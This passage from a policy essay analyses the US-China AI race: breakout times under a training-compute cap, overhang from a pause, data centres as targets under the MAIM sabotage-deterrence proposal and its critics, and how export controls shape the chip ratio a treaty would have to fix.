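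The United States and China aren't close in chips, although their best models have been only months apart. A wide gap may make the side that is behind more cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work in which a wider gap raises the risk between bitter enemies.

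In another version of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each benefits less from its own care. This version seems closer to AI, since every competitor runs powerful AI systems long before anyone has won. None of these percentages is a forecast, because nobody knows how to measure the decisiveness of the AI race, or the enmity between Washington and Beijing, on the scales these models use.

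### Secrecy, worst-case estimates and warning

The best argument for openness comes from the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how many missiles it had. But bad estimates can't have been the only cause of the race, because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after learning that it was ahead.

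Fear of an unseen German programme also helped start the atomic bomb project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, as an example of dangerous openness. The United States gave its own delayed programme priority and launched a satellite four months later. But much of the shock came from earlier ignorance, because American officials had underestimated Soviet progress. South Africa's nuclear programme is a better example of secrecy preserving stability. The country assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race.

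A build-up of AI chips usually gives more warning than a new method does. A developer has to order the chips, arrange the electricity and put up the building before it can start a very large run at a new site. A rival that notices has time to ask questions, build its own site or propose a limit.

Warning can also give a government a deadline for attacking first. According to research cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the estimated time until a rival completes a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of the weapons programme. Japan attacked in 1941 after calculating when the growing American navy would surpass its own. A government that could watch a rival's largest data centre approach completion might make a similar calculation.

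### Breakout from a compute cap

The warning a treaty provides depends on its breakout time, which is how long a state that abandons the limit would need to gain something important. Inspectors have to notice the violation and governments have to respond within that time.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but lets each side keep its chips for customers and research. The table shows how long a run of ten times the limit would take if each chip averaged 40% of an H100's peak speed and a state could use all its chips together.

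| H100-equivalents available | Time to perform 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|
| **100,000** | 290 days |
| **1 million** | 29 days |
| **1.7 million** (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 17 days |
| **5 million** | 6 days |

A state could shorten these times without breaking the treaty. It could train a model to just below the cap, store the parameters and resume training later. Reaching 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then take half as long as starting from scratch. It could also develop better methods and keep them secret until it left the treaty. If these methods were three times as efficient, the 17-day run would reach the same capability in less than six days. An estimate based on chips and published methods is therefore closer to the longest likely breakout time than to the shortest.

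The same problem affects a temporary pause. Both sides might stop large training runs for two years but keep buying chips and doing research. If the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold and efficiency tripled each year, effective compute would grow about 61-fold during the pause. A month of training after the pause would then accomplish about as much as five years of training before it. AI researchers call such an accumulation an overhang.

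The calculation exaggerates the danger somewhat. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, and researchers would struggle to improve methods they couldn't test at full scale. The pause also wouldn't create the extra capability, since the same chips and methods would have produced it earlier without the pause. But the pause would compress two years of gradual progress into one abrupt step, leaving rivals less time to react and safety researchers no intermediate models to study.

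START I guarded against a similar danger by requiring each side to destroy some of its old warhead platforms. The equivalent for AI would be to destroy surplus chips or seal them in monitored buildings. That would lengthen the breakout time, but it would take those chips out of use, and keeping chips in use is the main advantage of capping training runs instead of chips.

### Large data centres as targets

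Data centres that inspectors can find by satellite are also easier to target with missiles. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They point out that if this is true, China and Russia have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could attack data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons, conventional weapons or conceivably a limited nuclear strike. The paper cites a war game about such a race in which the states that fell behind regularly started direct military conflicts.

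Secrecy offers little protection. If spies can get into the project, the rival can steal its results and keep up. If they can't, the rival may decide that only force can prevent its defeat.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather hold back if the other does. They illustrate this with a payoff of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will, so even very poor verification could be good enough.

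The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, a state needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival won't race. If it rises to 12, racing is always better, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman keep the payoff low because a lone racer still risks war, losing control of the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Leaders who believe they can manage those risks would need much better verification, or would not sign at all.

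Fear of attack could also make compute harder to count. A government that expected a strike might spread its chips over many small sites, put some on military bases and stop publishing their locations. A rival could easily mistake these protective measures for preparations to cheat.

### Threatening sabotage to prevent a race

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using this vulnerability to keep the peace, through a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was the chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival use superintelligence to dominate it, and that a state that tried to should expect others to sabotage its project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and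 if necessary by physically attacking its data centres.

To make this less dangerous, they recommend that states agree on how sabotage would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and eventually allow inspections. They don't expect a moratorium to hold without verification. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against critics, noting that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that most AI companies have weak security.

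For the plan to work, rivals must be able to observe more than buildings. The clearest trigger that Hendrycks and Khoja name is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. From outside, that could look like ordinary inference, and thousands of research agents might run on a tiny fraction of one company's chips. A rival could use satellites to learn where to strike, but it would need spies, informants or inspectors inside the company to know when. The deterrent therefore depends on observing the algorithmic race, which is much harder than counting chips.

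In a RAND Corporation commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. They also doubt the threat would deter, since a state that abandons its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would carry the risk of a mistaken attack, with or without their proposal, and that even a state determined to continue would have to spend money on defences and might choose less threatening methods. Their reply about deterrence is reasonable, but their reply about mistaken attacks is weaker, because a government that has publicly promised sabotage, and has forces ready to carry it out, may find it easier to act on a doubtful report.

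Critics also disagree about how quickly a state could gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from David Abecassis that recursion might produce one within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They reply that it would take months to years in most projections, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier triggers. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either side could get a decisive lead at all when the United States and China are only months apart. If they are right, there is less reason to attack, but a government can't be sure of that in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that automated research could quickly turn a lead of months into a much larger one.

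Better defences would not necessarily make a race more stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, the deterrent would rest on threats to launch missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as drastic escalation.

Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who helped write the RAND commentary, recommend nearly the opposite in separate work. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Missiles on submarines made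 a surprise nuclear attack pointless because enough of them would survive to retaliate. Similarly, an AI industry that could survive sabotage would give a rival less reason to attempt it.

Unlike a nuclear submarine, which preserves the balance between two powers by surviving an attack, an AI project that survives might go on to overturn that balance. Making AI projects resilient to attack is therefore the better policy if the main danger is that a rival attacks a project that would never have produced a decisive lead. Leaving them vulnerable is better if such a lead is likely and rivals can tell when to intervene, which they probably can't with today's monitoring.

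### Who would accept a ratio

A treaty on compute would have to set a ratio between the two sides' computing power, even if it only froze existing levels. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual agreement. American control over advanced chips makes them an obvious target.

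In September 2026, neither government showed much interest in a slowdown. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that Trump had written that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. On the same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. Although this reading is hostile, a freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead in chips.

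The form of the limit matters as much as its size. Suppose the United States has seven times as many chips as China. The table compares each country's effective compute under two possible treaties.

| | Freeze at present stocks | Equal ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| **Same methods** | US leads 7 to 1 | Level |
| **American methods twice as efficient** | US leads 14 to 1 | US leads 2 to 1 |
| **Chinese methods twice as efficient** | US leads 3.5 to 1 | China leads 2 to 1 |

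The side with more chips prefers the freeze, while a side with fewer chips but better methods gains most from equal ceilings. Because methods are secret, each side must also wonder why the other would sign. If China offered equal ceilings on generous terms, American officials might suspect that it had found a much more efficient way to train. An accurate count of every chip would not remove that suspicion.

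An equal limit on training runs also leaves the two countries with different breakout times. If the United States could perform a forbidden run in 17 days, China, with a seventh of the chips, would need about four months. China would have good reason to ask for equal chip stocks as well as equal limits, much the same reason Japan had to ask for a common upper limit on navies.

Negotiators have looked for ways to compensate a state for staying behind. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of gap. Sharing may also be hard to combine with American export controls, which are meant to keep China behind.

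Those controls help set the compute ratio from which any negotiation would start. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital had left Chinese AI laboratories short of compute. Estimates of the American advantage vary. Customs records suggest about seven to one, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from ten to one. Two governments that disagreed this much about the baseline would struggle to agree on a fair reduction.

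American policy could also change the ratio quickly. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that the number of chips matters as much as their quality, and reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so two million of them would have roughly doubled China's stock at the end of 2025 and cut the American lead from 7:1 to about 3.5:1. The United States lifted its outright ban on such sales in January 2026, but a Washington Times commentary that spring said companies had not yet completed any, partly because of China's own policy. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American controls as still caught between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and predicted a middle path.

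People who favour strict controls argue that China will agree to a joint pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing. There is some precedent, since Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922 partly because it couldn't afford an open building race. But strict controls also give China a reason to make more of its own chips and smuggle in others, which are the hardest chips for outsiders to count. Licensed sales would weaken the American lead, but they would leave records of what was sold and to whom, and the United States could require buyers to accept location checks.
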